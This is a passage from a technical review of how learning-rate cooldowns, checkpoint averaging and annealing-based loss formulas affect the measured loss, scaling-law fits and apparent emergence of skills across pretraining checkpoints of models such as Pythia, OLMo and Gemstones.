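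Scores also differed between web-only controls. A control with 5 billion tokens scored 7.9 on HumanEval and one with 10 billion scored 16.0, while their MMLU scores were almost the same (55.2 and 55.6). The two may have started from different checkpoints, so length might not explain all of the difference. But a developer who changed branch length partway through a run could easily mistake such a jump for new programming ability.

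Marin found that a dataset's value also depended on the rest of the mixture. In its short cooldowns, replacing 30% of the usual text with sources such as scientific papers or Wikipedia lowered the loss on similar text but made the model worse at tasks. The team suspects that these sources contain fewer multiple-choice questions and other examples of tasks than the wider web. When half of the replacement text came from FLAN, a collection of tasks written as instructions, most of the mixtures beat the control. Using only FLAN as the replacement text did worse than the control. Later, the team added FLAN to a model that had already gone through a long cooldown, and its MMLU score fell slightly, from 65.3 to 65.1.

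A good result in a short test therefore may not carry over to a different mixture or a different starting point. The Olmo 3 team dealt with this by combining promising datasets in full cooldowns of 100 billion tokens, in five major rounds. *Using Scaling Laws for Data Source Utility Estimation in Domain-Specific Pre-Training* (2025) instead tests each source with cooldowns of six lengths, from 2.1 to 75 billion tokens, to estimate how the benefit would grow with longer cooldowns. The six runs take about 147 billion tokens per source, more than all 19 OLMo 2 microanneals combined.

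This experience suggests that even very short cooldowns can be used to track changes of tens of points. Tracking changes of one or two points requires longer cooldowns and repeated runs.

### Model suites with cooled branches

Branches also reduce the compute needed to fit scaling laws, which are formulas that predict loss from a model's size and the amount of training text. With cosine schedules, each combination of model size and training length requires its own run. Hägele and colleagues estimated how much compute branches would have saved in Chinchilla, a scaling study by DeepMind, assuming four training lengths of 10, 15, 20 and 25 tokens per weight. Separate runs take a total of 70 tokens per weight. With 10% cooldowns, one main run of 22.5 tokens per weight and four branches totaling 7 would be enough. The total of 29.5 is 42% of the original compute, which matches their estimate of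 2.36 × 10²³ operations instead of 5.59 × 10²³.

McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues released 22 models built this way in *Gemstones* (2025), with 50 million to 2 billion weights in many combinations of width and depth. They trained each model on 350 billion tokens at a constant learning rate, saving a checkpoint every 2 billion. For the first 100 billion tokens, they also cooled every fifth checkpoint, lowering the rate linearly to zero over additional tokens equal to 10% of those already seen. Each model therefore has ten cooled versions, trained on 11 to 110 billion tokens. These branches took 55 billion extra tokens per model, or 55% of the 100 billion they cover, the same overhead as in the 10-trillion-token example.

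With these checkpoints, they could test whether raw and cooled losses lead to the same advice about model size. Scaling laws often say that the best size grows as a power of the available computation:

best number of weights = constant × computationˢ

McLeish and colleagues estimated s in two ways. The first uses only the models with the lowest loss for their computation. The second fits the formula L = A/pᵃ + B/Tᵇ + E to all the losses, where L is the loss, p is the number of weights, T is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants.

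| Losses used | s from the lowest-loss models | s from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Raw, up to 100 billion tokens | 0.499 | 0.699 |
| Cooled, 11 to 110 billion tokens | 0.597 | 0.699 |

For a hundred times more computation, the lowest-loss method gives a model about 10 times larger when applied to the raw losses and about 16 times larger when applied to the cooled ones. But this method is sensitive to the choice of checkpoints. Using only raw checkpoints after 120 billion tokens gave an exponent of 0.799, a larger shift than cooling caused. There were also far fewer cooled checkpoints than raw ones, which may account for some of the difference between the raw and cooled results.

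Cooling made almost no difference to the value of s from the formula method. This is consistent with cooling lowering every model's loss by about the same amount, which would change only E. McLeish and colleagues adjusted the learning rate to model size, unlike Yano and colleagues, whose larger model had the larger gap. The match in s is only indirect evidence of a constant gap, because s depends on both a and b, and changes in the two could cancel out.

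## Estimating cooled performance without running a cooldown

Two ways of estimating cooled performance take less compute than training a cooled branch. Developers can average the weights of checkpoints they have already saved, or they can use a formula that predicts the loss from the learning rates of the whole run. They can run benchmarks on the averaged model, whereas the formula predicts only loss.

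### Why averaging lowers the loss

Checkpoint averaging, also called merging, takes the mean of each weight across several checkpoints of one run. In the river-valley picture, checkpoints from the constant phase lie on different sides of the valley, so averaging them partly cancels their offsets from the middle. In the made-up valley below, the loss is the river's altitude plus 0.01x², where x is the distance from the middle. The river drops by 0.004 between checkpoints.

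| | x | River's altitude | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1 | 3 | 2.512 | 2.602 |
| Checkpoint 2 | −2 | 2.508 | 2.548 |
| Checkpoint 3 | −2 | 2.504 | 2.544 |
| Checkpoint 4 (latest) | 3 | 2.500 | 2.590 |
| Average of the four | 0.5 | 2.506 | 2.5085 |

The average has a much lower loss than any of the four checkpoints. A perfect cooldown from the latest checkpoint would reach a slightly lower loss, 2.500 or below. The average is still a little off-center, which adds 0.0025 to its loss, and it lies further upstream than the latest checkpoint, which adds 0.006. Averaging over a longer stretch of the run usually reduces the first error but increases the second.

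If the sideways positions of N checkpoints are unrelated, averaging the checkpoints divides the expected height above the river by N. Averaging two removes half of the height, and averaging ten removes nine tenths. Checkpoints saved thousands of steps apart should be nearly unrelated along the steep directions of the valley, where the weights settle quickly. Along the gentlest directions, they may still be on the same side of the river, so averaging helps less.

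*Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (Li, Ma and colleagues at ByteDance, 2025) offers a similar explanation. It approximates the loss near its minimum by a bowl and argues that merging works when the checkpoints deviate from the minimum in complementary directions. Such deviations increase the gain, but even without them, the merged model's loss in any bowl is at most the mean loss of the checkpoints. The merged model may still be worse than the latest checkpoint if the older ones are much worse.

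### How an average imitates a decay

*WSM* derives a direct link between checkpoint averaging and learning-rate decay. Each checkpoint equals the first one in the window plus all the updates since then. If we average four checkpoints with equal weights, the updates between the first and second appear in three of the four, so they enter the average at three-quarters strength. The updates between the second and third enter at half strength, and those between the third and fourth at a quarter. Averaging with equal weights therefore mimics a linear learning-rate decay.

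In general, let the checkpoints be numbered from 0 to k, and let cⱼ be the weight on checkpoint j. The updates made just before checkpoint i enter the average with strength

wᵢ = cᵢ + cᵢ₊₁ + … + cₖ

To imitate a chosen decay, one picks the strengths and works backwards:

cₖ = wₖ, cⱼ = wⱼ − wⱼ₊₁, c₀ = 1 − w₁

For the square-root curve, the strengths at a quarter, a half and three quarters of the window are 0.50, 0.29 and 0.13. The weights on the four checkpoints are then 0.50, 0.21, 0.16 and 0.13, so the oldest checkpoint gets half of the total weight. An exponential moving average instead gives the newest checkpoint the most weight, which corresponds to a learning rate that stays high for most of the decay and then falls steeply.

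Averaging checkpoints is algebraically identical to scaling down the updates between them, but it only approximates a real cooldown. In a real cooldown, smaller steps lead the model to different weights, where it computes different gradients. The average uses updates made while the model was still bouncing around at the full learning rate.

### Averages compared with cooled models

In *WSM*, Ant Group's Ling team tested the method on Ling-mini, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 1.4 billion of its 16.3 billion weights for each token. The team started from a checkpoint trained on 10.2 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate. They then trained two copies on 400 billion tokens of higher-quality text, one with a square-root cooldown and one at the constant rate, and saved a checkpoint of the constant-rate copy every 25 billion tokens.

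The cooled model averaged 62.67 over a large set of benchmarks. Averages of the constant-rate checkpoints scored 63.95 with equal weights, 64.06 with square-root weights and 63.01 with an exponential moving average. Each score comes from the best checkpoint of its kind, and the Ling team tried several window lengths for the averages, so part of the averages' lead may come from having more candidates. The cooled model had the lower loss, at 0.675 compared with 0.697 for the averaged model. The team takes this mismatch as a sign that the averaged model generalizes better, but benchmark scores also didn't track differences in loss in experiments by Yano and colleagues.

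*WSM* also reports an experiment closer to how a developer would monitor a run. It compares 100-billion-token cooldowns started at 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 trillion tokens with equally weighted averages of four checkpoints from the preceding 100 billion tokens. The averaged models' scores closely followed the cooled models' scores throughout the run.

The team also varied how many checkpoints it averaged within a window of 80 billion tokens. The next table gives the mean score over four benchmark categories: general knowledge, math, code and professional knowledge. It leaves out language tasks because the jump from 65 for the raw checkpoint to about 80 for all the averages suggests that the scores came from different sets of tests.

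| Checkpoints averaged | Spacing (billion tokens) | Mean score | Gain over raw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (raw) | | 59.0 | |
| 2 | 40 | 60.2 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 20 | 61.0 | 2.1 |
| 8 | 10 | 61.3 | 2.4 |
| 16 | 5 | 61.3 | 2.3 |

Averaging two checkpoints gave about half of the gain, and averaging four gave most of it. This is roughly what we would expect if averaging N checkpoints leaves 1/N of the noise, although that rule applies to loss and may not hold for scores.

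Li and colleagues worked with larger models, with up to 70 billion weights in ordinary models and 200 billion in mixtures of experts. On the programming test HumanEval, merging raised the score of a model with 13 billion weights from 31.1 to 36.6 and that of one with 100 billion from 54.3 to 61.6. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so these gains amount to 9 and 12 more problems solved. Other benchmarks also improved at most sizes, so the whole pattern is unlikely to be due to chance.

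They also compared averages directly with a cooldown. They split the 13-billion-weight model's run at 1.4 trillion tokens and trained both copies for another 250 billion, one at a constant learning rate and one with a falling rate. At first, averages of the constant-rate checkpoints did much better than either copy, as expected when the second copy's learning rate had hardly fallen. The more useful result is that the averages and the cooled model had comparable scores by the end.

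For loss, the best evidence comes from much smaller models. In *Anytime Pretraining*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) trained models with 150 and 300 million weights on up to about 106 billion tokens. They held the learning rate constant and kept an exponential moving average of the weights. At several points they compared the loss of the averaged weights with that of a separate cosine run tuned for exactly that length. They chose the settings of the constant-rate runs at about 13 billion tokens for the smaller model and 26 billion for the larger. From those points on, the smaller model's averaged weights had a loss at most 0.0051 above that of the cosine runs, and the larger model's always had a lower loss than the cosine runs.

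Hägele and colleagues found that averaging closed only part of the gap. They used a window of fixed length, which may explain why their result differs from that of Meterez and colleagues, who let the window grow with the run. In the growing window, an update's influence halves after about 4% of the steps so far, or 4,000 steps at step 100,000. Marin's running average had a half-life of only about 140 steps throughout the run, which is probably too short to cancel the slower bouncing.

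The length of the window may also explain why exponential averages worked well here but poorly in *WSM*. An exponential average of a few widely spaced checkpoints depends mostly on the latest ones. *Extra-Merge* (2026) likewise reports that an equal average of eight GPT-2 small checkpoints, saved 500 steps apart, had a lower loss than exponential averages. Li and colleagues found that the choice of weights mattered early in training but made little difference later.

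### How much of the gain was already in the weights

As with the averages of Hägele and colleagues, anything an average gains over the raw checkpoints was already present in those checkpoints' weights. In both large experiments, the averages matched or beat the cooled models on benchmarks, so noise in the raw weights is enough to explain the raw checkpoints' lower benchmark scores.

Two other results support this. When the Ling team averaged checkpoints from within a cooldown, or cooled a model that was already an average, the final scores were no better than with a cooldown alone. If averaging and cooling fixed different problems, doing both should have helped. Meterez and colleagues repeated their comparison with batches 16 times as large, which makes the gradients less noisy. The constant-rate average then generally beat the cosine runs beyond the shortest length, as one would expect if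 decay mainly reduces noise.

The share of a cooldown's gain that the average misses varies by model. In the small models of Meterez and colleagues, the average missed at most 0.005, less than a tenth of the roughly 0.06 that a cooldown typically gained at that size. In Ling-mini it missed 0.022, but the share is uncertain because the Ling team gives no loss for the raw model. If the full gap were between 0.05 and 0.11, as in the runs of Yano and colleagues, the average would have missed between a fifth and nearly half of it. The share could be even larger, because Ling-mini's losses are much lower than in those runs and 0.022 is already 3% of its total loss.

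Some of the remaining gap arises because the average reflects an earlier point in training. Averaging can't show how much of the rest comes from leftover noise and how much from learning at low learning rates. It does give a lower bound on the progress hidden in the raw checkpoints, and in most of these experiments that bound is high.

### Formulas based on the learning rate

The second kind of estimate needs no saved weights. Tissue, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing*, propose that the loss after step s is

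L(s) = L₀ + A × S₁^(−α) − C × S₂

S₁ is the sum of all the learning rates up to step s. In the valley picture it measures the distance traveled downstream. L₀, A and α are constants that describe how the loss falls with S₁ when the rate doesn't change. S₂, which they call the annealing area, measures how far and how long ago the rate fell, and C converts it into loss. If ηᵢ is the learning rate at step i, S₂ is the sum over all steps of

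mᵢ = λ × mᵢ₋₁ + (ηᵢ₋₁ − ηᵢ)

Each cut in the learning rate adds to m, and that contribution is then multiplied by λ at every step. With λ = 0.999, which Tissue and colleagues used throughout, most of a cut's effect comes over the next thousand steps or so.

They introduced this delay because the loss responded late to changes in the learning rate. When they lowered the rate and then raised it, the loss kept falling for a while after the rate began to rise. Changing how quickly Adam's running average of squared gradients discounts old values did not affect the lag, and they did not find its cause. Weights take time to settle along the gentler directions of the valley, which would produce such a delay.

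Tissue and colleagues fitted the formula to two runs of a model with 594 million weights, one with a constant rate and one with a cosine schedule, both 20,000 steps long:

L = 2.628 + 0.429 × S₁^(−0.550) − 0.411 × S₂

With these values they predicted the loss curves of 60,000-step runs that used other schedules, and the mean error was about 0.2%. In another test, they fitted the formula to 30,000-step runs of a 1.7-billion-parameter model and accurately predicted the final drop in loss during a run of 350,000 steps and 1.4 trillion tokens.

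### A worked prediction

Suppose the 594-million-weight model has trained for 20,000 steps at its peak rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴. S₁ is 20,000 × 0.0002 = 4, and S₂ is zero because the rate has never fallen. (The formula treats warmup as if the rate had been at its peak.) The predicted raw loss is

2.628 + 0.429 × 4^(−0.550) = 2.828

What would the loss be after a cooldown in a straight line to zero over 2,000 steps? The average rate during the cooldown is half the peak, so S₁ rises by 0.2 to 4.2. The rate falls by 10⁻⁷ at each step, and adding up m over the 2,000 steps gives S₂ = 0.1136. The prediction is

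2.628 + 0.429 × 4.2^(−0.550) − 0.411 × 0.1136 = 2.628 + 0.195 − 0.047 = 2.776

If the model had instead trained for the same 2,000 steps at the peak rate, S₁ would be 4.4 and the loss would be 2.818. Ordinary progress accounts for 0.010 of the total drop of 0.052, and the annealing gap accounts for the other 0.042. A 0.2% error in the loss would be about 0.006, or roughly an eighth of the gap.

The same cooldown after 60,000 steps gives a gap of 0.046. The formula thus predicts a nearly constant gap within a run, as the valley theory does. This agreement is not independent evidence, because the form of the equation already rules out large changes in the gap.

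Such a prediction requires at least one run or branch with a falling learning rate, under the same settings. While the rate is constant, S₂ is zero, so the developer cannot estimate C from a raw curve alone. In the example, if one branch ended 0.047 below the value of the first two terms, C would be 0.047/0.1136, or about 0.41. The developer can then use this C to predict the results of many later branches without running them.

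A simpler correction would be to reduce the raw loss by a fixed percentage taken from other work. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* reports 2.45%, which would lower the loss here by 0.069, well above the 0.052 that the fitted formula gives for this cooldown. The percentage was stable within that family of models, but that doesn't imply it will fit a different family.

### A more detailed formula

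Tissue and colleagues' formula wrongly predicts that the loss keeps falling when the learning rate stays at zero after a cooldown, even though the weights no longer move. In the example, S₂ would keep growing from 0.1136 towards 0.2, lowering the predicted loss by another 0.036. To correct this, Tissue and colleagues tried multiplying each step's contribution by a power of the learning rate, but the fitted power was close to zero and the fit hardly changed.

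Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*, avoid the problem by measuring the delay in learning rates instead of steps:

L(t) = L₀ + A × (S₁ + S_W)^(−α) − B × Σ (ηₖ₋₁ − ηₖ) × G(ηₖ^(−γ) × Sₖ)

G(x) = 1 − (Cx + 1)^(−β)

Here S₁ is the sum of the learning rates since warmup, and S_W is the sum during warmup. The large sum runs over all steps k up to t. Each cut in the learning rate, ηₖ₋₁ − ηₖ, eventually lowers the loss by B times the size of the cut. G is the fraction of that reduction achieved by step t. It starts near zero and approaches one as Sₖ, the sum of the learning rates from step k to step t, increases. Once the learning rate reaches zero, Sₖ stops growing and so does the reduction. The other constants, C, β and γ, determine how quickly the reduction happens.

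They arrived at this form by cutting the learning rate abruptly at different moments and measuring the extra drop in loss. In one example, the drop grew to about 0.09 and then leveled off. Its size depended mainly on how far the rate fell. Extending the first stage from 4,000 to 28,000 steps made little difference, which is more direct evidence for a stable gap than the fit of either formula. They also derived a similar law for a bowl-shaped loss with noisy gradients, where B is a quarter of the total noise variance across all directions. The single-direction calculation in the theory section gives the same factor.

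Luo and colleagues tested the law by fitting it to three runs of at most 24,000 steps and then predicting the loss under other schedules, some 72,000 steps long. They fitted the formula of Tissue and colleagues to the same runs for comparison.

| Model size | Mean error, Tissue and colleagues | Mean error, Luo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 25 million | 0.0047 | 0.0039 |
| 100 million | 0.0068 | 0.0038 |
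| 400 million | 0.0071 | 0.0053 |

Changing only the random seed moved the smallest model's final loss by about 0.001, so both formulas leave errors larger than the variation between seeds. For that model, Luo and colleagues also tried simpler versions. Without any term for the falling learning rate, the mean error was 0.0378. Subtracting an amount proportional to the fall in the learning rate, with no delay, reduced it to 0.0077. Most of the correction therefore comes from the proportional relationship that the valley theory predicts, and the more elaborate terms handle timing.

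### When the estimates fail

Averages can be misleading early in training, when the model's weights are still changing quickly. At 204 billion tokens, merging checkpoints made Li and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter model worse if the checkpoints were 16 or 32 billion tokens apart, because the oldest ones came from the first part of the run. Later in training, the spacing mattered much less.

Checkpoints can also be too far apart. Li and colleagues found that the best spacing was about 8 billion tokens for that model and about 80 billion for the one with 100 billion weights. Ten checkpoints of the larger model at that spacing would span 720 billion tokens, and the middle of the window would be 360 billion tokens behind the latest checkpoint. If an outsider has only a few widely spaced checkpoints, their average may reflect the model as it was much earlier and could miss an ability it gained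 recently.

Changing the training text inside the window causes a similar error, because some of the averaged checkpoints come from before the change. The Ling team avoided this by taking its checkpoints from after the switch to better text. Averaging is also less informative once the learning rate has fallen. Li and colleagues saw smaller gains from it late in a cooldown, when the checkpoints already lie close together. On a cosine run, the gain from averaging would therefore shrink as training goes on, even if the model's hidden progress did not.

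The formulas can fail in more ways because they don't use the model's weights. Tissue and colleagues state their law for a fixed model size, dataset, batch size, warmup and peak learning rate. When they compared models of different sizes, loss fell more during a cooldown in larger models, so they had to add a factor for size. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026) uses the same annealing area, with λ = 0.996, for models trained on text and images. In those models, the loss reduction also depended on the data mixture, so a value of C fitted before the mixture changes may be wrong afterwards.

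A drifting run causes an error that is harder to see. If the weights grow at a constant learning rate, the effective learning rate falls, which should shrink the true gap. But S₂ stays at zero, so the formula predicts no change in the gap, and its other terms would include the shrinkage as ordinary progress.

Extrapolation is also risky. Luo and colleagues report that losses deviate slightly from the law's predictions in long runs and at high peak learning rates. For the 25-million-weight model, the law explained 99.75% of the variation in loss at a peak rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ and 99.40% at twice that rate. With λ set to 0.99 instead of 0.999, the formula of Tissue and colleagues predicts that shorter cooldowns and a different decay shape work better, so a value of λ that fits the early part of a run can still lead to a poor choice of cooldown.

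### Cost and accuracy compared with branches

| | Cooled branch | Checkpoint average | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra training | Often 50 to 100 billion tokens per reading | None | One or two short runs or branches with a falling rate |
| Result | Loss and benchmark scores | Loss and benchmark scores | Loss only |
| Error in loss | Noise between repeated branches | At most 0.005 too high in small models, 0.022 in Ling-mini | 0.004 to 0.007 on average in small models |
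| Timing | Available only after the cooldown | Describes a slightly earlier point in the run | Available at once, also for future steps |

Averaging mainly requires storage. It uses the weights but not the optimizer state, so at 32-bit precision ten copies of an eight-billion-parameter model take 320 gigabytes, about as much as three of Marin's full checkpoints. The Ling team found that a window of about 12 checkpoints was enough. Meterez and colleagues avoided storing old checkpoints by updating their averages during training, which required keeping one extra copy of the weights for each window length they tried.

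An average is accurate enough for comparing two points in a run if its error is the same at both. As with short cooldowns, a developer can check this by comparing the average with one full cooldown branch early in the run and another late in the run. The developer can also use these branches to test a formula, by fitting C to the first and predicting the result of the second. The developer should fix the length of the averaging window before looking at the scores, because picking the best of several windows at each point would overstate the model's performance.

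## Studies of how abilities develop across checkpoints

Developmental studies test a long series of checkpoints from one training run to find out when something changes. The change may be in a skill, such as answering exam questions, in an internal feature (a direction in the model's activations that represents a concept), or in the shape of the loss surface around the weights. Annealing a branch from every checkpoint would take a lot of compute, so these studies usually test the checkpoints as the developer saved them. The timing they report therefore depends partly on the learning rate at each step.

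### The public series and their schedules

Many of these studies use the models introduced in *Pythia* (2023). *Tending Towards Stability* (2024) describes the suite as 16 models in eight sizes, all trained for 143,000 steps on a cosine learning rate schedule with the text in the same order. Each model has 154 checkpoints: one at the start, ten at powers of two from step 1 to step 512, and one every 1,000 steps.

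In the suite's first release, the learning rate fell to 10% of its peak for models with up to 2.8 billion weights, but to zero for the two largest, with 6.9 and 12 billion. The last checkpoints of the largest models were more fully annealed, so comparing sizes near the end of training would have mixed the effect of size with that of the schedule. The developers called the inconsistency minor, but retrained the models and replaced the release in March 2023.

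The Pythia checkpoints up to step 1,000 have a different problem, because they were saved while the learning rate was still warming up. The warmup took 1,430 steps, according to *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026), which excluded that period from its analysis. If progress depends on the sum of the learning rates, as in the river-valley picture, the model at step 512 had made only as much progress as it would have in about 92 steps at the full rate. A skill that appears at step 512 in Pythia could appear much sooner in a run with a shorter warmup.

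The Allen Institute for AI released more than 500 checkpoints, 1,000 steps apart, with its first *OLMo* (2024) models, and long series for the two generations that followed. The schedules of the main series differ considerably:

| Series | Learning rate in pretraining | Rate at the last pretraining checkpoint | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Cosine over 143,000 steps | 10% of peak | Nothing |
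| OLMo 2 7B | Cosine planned for 5 trillion tokens, stopped at 4 trillion | 19% of peak | Linear decay to zero on new text |
| Olmo 3 32B | Cosine planned for 5.93 trillion tokens, stopped at 5.5 trillion | Near the cosine's minimum | Linear decay on new text |
| Gemstones | Constant for 350 billion tokens | 100% of peak | Cooled branches from the first 100 billion tokens |

Studies that combine model series can mix different learning-rate schedules. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) examines the order in which skills emerge, using models from Pythia, OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and LLM360, another open project. It samples checkpoints from up to the first trillion tokens of each run. At one trillion tokens, the learning rate of OLMo 2 7B was still about 91% of its peak, while the Pythia models had completed their whole schedule in about 300 billion tokens. This makes it hard to compare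 exactly when a skill emerges in different models, but the design is good for studying order, because the schedule is unlikely to be the reason if one skill comes before another in both families.

Comparisons between the last pretraining checkpoint and the released model need particular care. For OLMo 2 7B, *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses checkpoints up to step 928,646, the last of pretraining, and then the released model. Between the two, the model went through mid-training, which used new text and a falling learning rate, and several models were averaged. On a graph of the whole run, the jump in GSM8K scores during the short mid-training stage would look like a sudden late leap in mathematical ability. The study lists its OLMo 3 checkpoints by training stage, which makes this mistake easier to avoid.

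### How the schedule shifts the dates

A small calculation shows how large the errors can be. Suppose a model trains on 300 billion tokens, and its loss after a cooldown would be

cooled loss = 1.8 + 3 × D^(−0.3)

where D is the number of tokens so far, in billions. Suppose also that a skill shows up in a test once the loss of the tested weights falls to a certain level. At a constant learning rate, the raw loss is always 0.06 above the cooled loss. On a cosine schedule that ends at 10% of the peak, the gap starts at 0.06 and shrinks in proportion to the learning rate. For simplicity, both runs make the same underlying progress. The table gives the date of three skills in billions of tokens.

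| Loss at which the skill appears | Cooled branches | Raw, constant rate | Raw, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.60 | 82 | 106 | 100 |
| 2.45 | 164 | 226 | 185 |
| 2.36 | 269 | Not within the run | 280 |

At a constant learning rate, the first skill appears 24 billion tokens late and the second 62 billion late. The gap in loss is 0.06 in both cases, but the loss falls more slowly as training goes on, so the model needs more tokens to make up the gap. The third skill never appears. A researcher would conclude that 300 billion tokens were not enough to learn it, although a cooldown from the last checkpoint would reveal it.

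The dates from the cosine run are also late, but by at most 21 billion tokens. The cosine run mainly distorts the pace of progress. Over the second half of the run, the cosine loss falls by 0.152 and the cooled loss by 0.125, so nearly a fifth of the apparent progress comes from the falling learning rate.

An experiment in *ZEMA* shows how strong this effect can be. The model had 9 million weights and was trained on 3.2 billion tokens of simple stories, using a cosine schedule and a version of Adam. Its perplexities correspond to a drop in loss of 0.032 between 0.8 and 1.2 billion tokens, and of 0.076 between 2.4 and 2.8 billion. With a constant learning rate, progress would normally slow down, but here the loss fell more than twice as fast in the later interval. A researcher could easily mistake this for a phase of rapid learning. *ZEMA* warns that its value at 0.4 billion tokens is not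 what a run ending at that point would have reached.

Noise in the weights may affect some skills more than it affects the loss. Suppose it completely hides a skill until the learning rate has fallen to a third of its peak. On the cosine schedule above, the skill would appear about two thirds of the way through the run, however early the model learned it. That is at about 200 billion tokens in a run planned for 300 billion, and about 400 billion in a run planned for 600 billion. A skill that depends only on how much text the model has seen should appear after roughly the same number of tokens in both runs. Comparing two runs of different lengths can therefore help distinguish late learning from an effect of the schedule.

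When the checkpoints come from only one run, the cause of a jump in score is often unclear. On the test of how-to procedures in *How2Everything*, OLMo 2 7B scored 7.10, 7.66, 8.39, 8.84 and 10.43 at five checkpoints about 186,000 steps apart. The last gain is more than twice as large as any of the others, and it came while the learning rate fell from about 37% to 19% of its peak. The 1B model's learning rate was also falling over its last 770,000 steps, but its score only rose from 1.51 to 1.59. The 7B model's jump could be an effect of the learning rate schedule, real learning or chance.

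The worked example probably exaggerates the error for many benchmarks. It assumes that scores follow the loss of the tested weights, but Yano and colleagues found large gaps in loss with almost no gap in average scores. In that case, the dates given for when abilities appear would be roughly right even though the loss was too high.

### Whether the order survives

The skills appear in the same order in all three columns of the table. This holds whenever the gap affects every skill equally, because a skill that needs a lower loss must then appear later. But real skills differ in how much they gain from a cooldown. In the OLMo 2 team's experiments, a cooldown on the original text raised multiple-choice scores by 4.4 points but did not improve GSM8K scores.

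If noise delayed the second skill in the table, so that it appeared at 226 billion tokens instead of 164 billion, raw checkpoints would put it in the wrong order with a fourth skill that was unaffected by noise and appeared at 200 billion, but in the right order if the fourth skill appeared at 250 billion. An order found on raw checkpoints is thus more reliable when the skills appear far apart or the tests are similar. It is least reliable when the skills appear close together and the tests differ, as with picking a likely sentence and writing out a calculation.

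### Ability plotted against loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) plotted test scores against pretraining loss instead of training step. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens, and tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens on 12 English and Chinese datasets.

On eight of the datasets, scores rose steadily as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, the Chinese exam set C-Eval, GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K), all three models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. For the two exam sets, Du and colleagues also measured the probability the model gave to the right answer, which can improve gradually even while the model is still choosing wrong options. The same threshold appeared in this measure, so right-or-wrong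 scoring had not caused it.

Plotting scores against loss avoids much of the dating problem. An unannealed checkpoint has a higher loss than its annealed version and often a lower score, so it may be an earlier point on the same curve. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models, each with its own complete cosine schedule. The finished models followed the same trend as their mid-run checkpoints, which were more scattered.

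None of the 28 finished models reached a loss below the 2.2 threshold, so the threshold was estimated from mid-run checkpoints of the three long runs. Their losses probably include some annealing gap. If the gap was 0.08, for example, and a cooldown lowers the loss without improving exam scores, a finished model would start to improve only at a loss of about 2.12. If a cooldown improves both together, the threshold stays at 2.2. The claim that all four hard datasets share a threshold is uncertain for the same reason, since a cooldown may help exam questions more than math.

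The broader findings should hold up better. Performance on the eight easier datasets improved from the start of training, long before performance on the four hard ones, and no plausible gap would reverse that order. Models of all three sizes also followed the same curve. A gap that grew with model size could have separated their curves, but Du and colleagues gave their larger models lower peak learning rates and larger batches, both of which should keep the gap small.

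### Stages in the shape of the loss surface

Some researchers divide training into stages using the local learning coefficient, a measure of model complexity from a branch of statistics called singular learning theory. Roughly, the coefficient is lower when the model's weights can vary more without raising the loss. Researchers plot it over training, treat long flat stretches or turning points in the curve as boundaries between stages, and then look for changes inside the model at those times.

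To estimate the coefficient, they sample many settings of the weights near the checkpoint, favoring those with a low loss, and calculate

coefficient = nβ × (mean loss of the samples − loss of the checkpoint)

where n is the number of training examples and β controls how strongly the sampling favors a low loss. The theory behind this formula assumes that the checkpoint is at a local minimum, but a checkpoint from a high learning rate sits partway up the valley wall. The samples can drift down towards the floor, so the difference in the brackets comes out too small, and the estimate can even be negative. If the samples are free to reach the floor, the estimate is too low by nβ times the checkpoint's height above it. With an invented nβ of 100 and a height of 0.06, it would be 6 too low. In practice, researchers keep the samples close to the checkpoint, which reduces the error.

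If the learning rate is constant and the gap stays about constant, the error should too. It then lowers the whole curve without moving the stage boundaries. When the learning rate falls, the error shrinks and the estimate rises, even if the model's structure has not changed. Belloni and colleagues also found that curvature itself rose during cooldowns, so the surface around the weights may really change. A stage that begins when the learning rate starts to fall is therefore weak evidence of a new phase of learning. Stage boundaries found while the rate is constant are much more reliable, as is the order of the changes found inside the model during that period.

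### Features followed through training

Interpretability researchers break a model's internal numbers down into features, often with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds those numbers from a few active features at a time. If they train a separate autoencoder for each checkpoint, they have to match up the features afterwards, which *Learning to Read Out* (2026) notes is error-prone. A crosscoder avoids this step by learning a single set of features for many checkpoints at once. Each feature has its own vector at each checkpoint, and the vector's length shows how strongly the feature is present. Changes in that length show when the feature emerges or fades.

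*Learning to Read Out* applies a method of this kind to the model's output layer, which has a row of weights for each token. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) applies crosscoders to the model's internal activations. It compares a feature's strength across checkpoints on a scale from 0 to 1 and estimates how much the model's performance depends on the feature.

A falling learning rate could make features seem to grow. Suppose each row of weights is scaled to the same length before the analysis, and noise accounts for 20% of the squared length at a high learning rate and 2% at the end of a cosine schedule. The real features' share then rises from 80% to 98%, which increases their measured lengths by about 11% (√(0.98/0.80) = 1.11) even if the model has learned nothing new. This increase affects all features alike, so it shouldn't change their relative strengths. A feature that grows while others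 shrink is therefore good evidence of development, but a general strengthening late in a cosine run is not.

The date when a feature first appears should be fairly reliable if the feature starts from nothing and grows several times over. A date based on a fixed threshold is less reliable, because a weak feature can cross the threshold when the noise drops. Estimates of a feature's effect on performance are even less reliable, because they depend on how well the rest of the model works at that checkpoint.

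*Latent Taxonomies* (2026) continues training Pythia and OLMo 2 checkpoints for up to 10,000 steps to study how models generalize newly learned properties. To compare checkpoints from different points in pretraining, it uses the same learning rate for every checkpoint of a given model, 3 × 10⁻⁴ for Pythia 160M and 4 × 10⁻⁴ for OLMo 2 1B. Otherwise, a late checkpoint would learn the new material with smaller updates than an early one. The shared rate doesn't anneal the checkpoints, but after enough training at that rate, they should all be about equally noisy.

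### Scatter between neighboring checkpoints

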